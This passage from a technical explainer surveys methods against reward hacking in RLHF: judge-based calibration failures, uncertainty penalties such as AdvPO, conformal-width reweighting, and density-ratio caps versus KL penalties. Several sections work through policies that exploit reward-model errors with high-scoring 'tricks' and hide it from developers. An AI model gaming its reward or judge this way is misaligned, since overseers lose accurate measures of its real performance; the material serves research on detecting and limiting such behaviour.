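In the experiments with changing policies, a fixed rule determined whether a choice was a failure. If the judge's verdict determines this instead, the guarantee no longer applies to real failures. Suppose the judge accepts every C answer. All 999 calibration answers then count as successes, including the ten C answers. The worst-case estimate is still only 5.7% for the fully trained policy, so the search raises the cap until it has no effect. The developer releases a policy that fails 60% of the time, with an apparent guarantee that it fails at most 10% of the time.

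The true failure rate is at most the rate of failures the judge flags plus the rate of failures it overlooks, and the search controls only the flagged ones. The rate of overlooked failures can grow by at most a factor of the largest density ratio. If 1% of the old answers are overlooked failures and that ratio is 2.8, at most 2.8% of the new answers are. But this bound helps only if something else keeps the ratio small, because overlooked failures don't stop the search.

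The loss therefore has to come from reference outcomes, even if the judge still supplies the training reward. Physicians need to grade only the old policy's answers, a considerable advantage over recalibration.

### Penalising uncertain rewards during training

Another approach penalizes the policy for outputs whose rewards are uncertain. Early versions used several reward models and subtracted a multiple of the variance in their scores from the mean. This requires a lot of memory, and it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake.

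Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced AdvPO, which needs only one reward model. The model's last layer turns an answer into a list of numbers e, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is proportional to

√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where the matrix M summarises the answers in the preference data. It is large when an answer looks unlike those answers. AdvPO then trains the policy against the least favourable weights within a confidence region. Since the same weights apply to every answer, this is less pessimistic than assuming the worst for each answer separately. The confidence region rests on a theorem about infinitely wide networks, not on a calibration set.

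In a test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgments, the uncertainty during ordinary training grew with the gap between the larger and smaller reward models' scores. With AdvPO, the uncertainty stayed stable and the larger model's score stayed high.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human labellers compare answers from policies trained on real human preferences. On summarisation, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 18%. Part of this advantage came from good reference summaries, which AdvPO also uses. Against ordinary training with the same references, it won 55% and lost 39%. On dialogue, it won 31% against ordinary training and lost 20%, with the rest tied. These comparisons measure the quality of answers, not the coverage of any interval.

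How large should such a penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from a distribution over possible rewards r:

−β · ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

If the distribution is normal, this equals its mean minus its variance divided by 2β. If β were set to the KL penalty's coefficient, which was 0.01 in the medical runs, a standard deviation of 0.1 would produce a deduction of 0.5, half the scale. The two coefficients don't have to be equal, so a developer still has to choose β.

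### Reweighting by conformal width

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take the uncertainty from a conformal interval. Their reward model predicts several percentiles of an answer's rating, and a held-out set determines how many neighbouring percentile ranges the interval must include. During GRPO training, the method converts the width of each interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise from the variance of the scores in the group, which leaves an estimate of the real differences, s². The update for an answer with score r is then proportional to

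s²/(s² + noise) · (r − group average)/s.

Pan and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which a verbose answer scores 20, a helpful one scores 8, and the average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the verbose answer an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the verbose answer and 4 for each of the others, the new formula gives about +0.38 and −0.20. Training then reinforces the verbose answer much less, but it still discourages the helpful one because the verbose answer raises the average.

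The reweighting cannot change the sign of an update, because it only multiplies by positive numbers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the sign is what matters, since it determines whether an answer becomes more or less probable. Its method, built around the reliability of the sign, did better than AdvPO and an ensemble penalty in most settings, as scored by a stronger reward model.

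Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals identify reliable scores. For the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals, the table gives R², the share of the variation in each dataset's ratings that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
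| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Width is clearly informative on these fixed datasets, though only slightly more so than the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no results for a policy trained with it. They leave that test to future work and acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable.

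### Does the width stay meaningful?

The width is a learned prediction, so training can exploit its errors too. Suppose the old policy has two tricks that each get a score of 0.95 for an answer worth 0.45. The reward model predicts a wide margin for one trick and a narrow margin for the other. The table shows the results of KL-penalised training with β = 0.05 on the score alone and on the score minus the margin.

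| Answer | Score | True grade | Margin | Before training | Trained on score | Trained on score minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 98% | 25% | 40% |
| Trick with a wide margin | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1% | 38% | almost 0% |
| Trick with a narrow margin | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1% | 38% | 60% |

The penalty helps by reducing the total share of tricks from 75% to 60%, but it makes coverage worse because it removes the overrated answers that the interval still covered and leaves the ones the interval misses. The margins cover 99% of answers before training, 62% after training on the score alone and only 40% after training with the penalty. The average margin barely changes, from 0.105 to 0.10, so the developer would see no sign of the problem.

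Pan and colleagues' formula rewards narrow intervals less directly, because it discourages a low-scoring answer more strongly when the interval is narrow. But if two answers have the same high score, it gives the larger boost to the one with the narrower interval.

We don't yet know how often real reward models are confidently wrong in this way. The AdvPO results are encouraging because the stronger model's score stayed high and the uncertainty stayed stable. Stable uncertainty alone would be weak evidence, since the policy in the table would also produce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in grid worlds, where an agent has far fewer ways to mislead its evaluator than a language model does.

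### How does a cap differ from a KL penalty?

An ordinary KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point, but its coefficient doesn't correspond to any error rate. In the bell-curve model, the same coefficient gives 61% coverage with one judge and 78% with a judge whose errors are half as large. To find a suitable coefficient, a developer would have to train policies with several values, collect new labels for each policy, and allow for the bias from choosing among them.

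A limit on the largest density ratio between the new and old policies also limits the error rate. If no rollout becomes more than ten times as probable, no kind of miss can become more than ten times as common, so a margin that misses 1% of the old policy's rollouts will miss at most 10% of the new policy's, provided the same rollout still has the same outcome. This bound needs no search or stability term. It applies directly to best-of-10 sampling, where the ratio never exceeds ten.

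KL divergence gives a much weaker bound because it is an average, so a policy can make a few bad answers much more likely while barely raising the divergence. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84. If the margin missed 1% of answers before selection, that divergence alone would allow a miss rate of up to 55%, whereas the limit of 16 on the probability ratio allows at most 16%. KL divergence would have to stay below about 0.14 to guarantee, on its own, a miss rate of at most 10%.

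The two methods work well together because a KL penalty during training keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the sampler rejects fewer drafts when the developer applies a cap afterwards. Prinster and colleagues tested a similar combination on a two-dimensional search problem with a hidden constraint and a 40% limit on violations. A standard cautious search method exceeded the limit at all three settings they tried, but with the cap added it stayed well below 40% at every setting and found solutions that were about as good or better.
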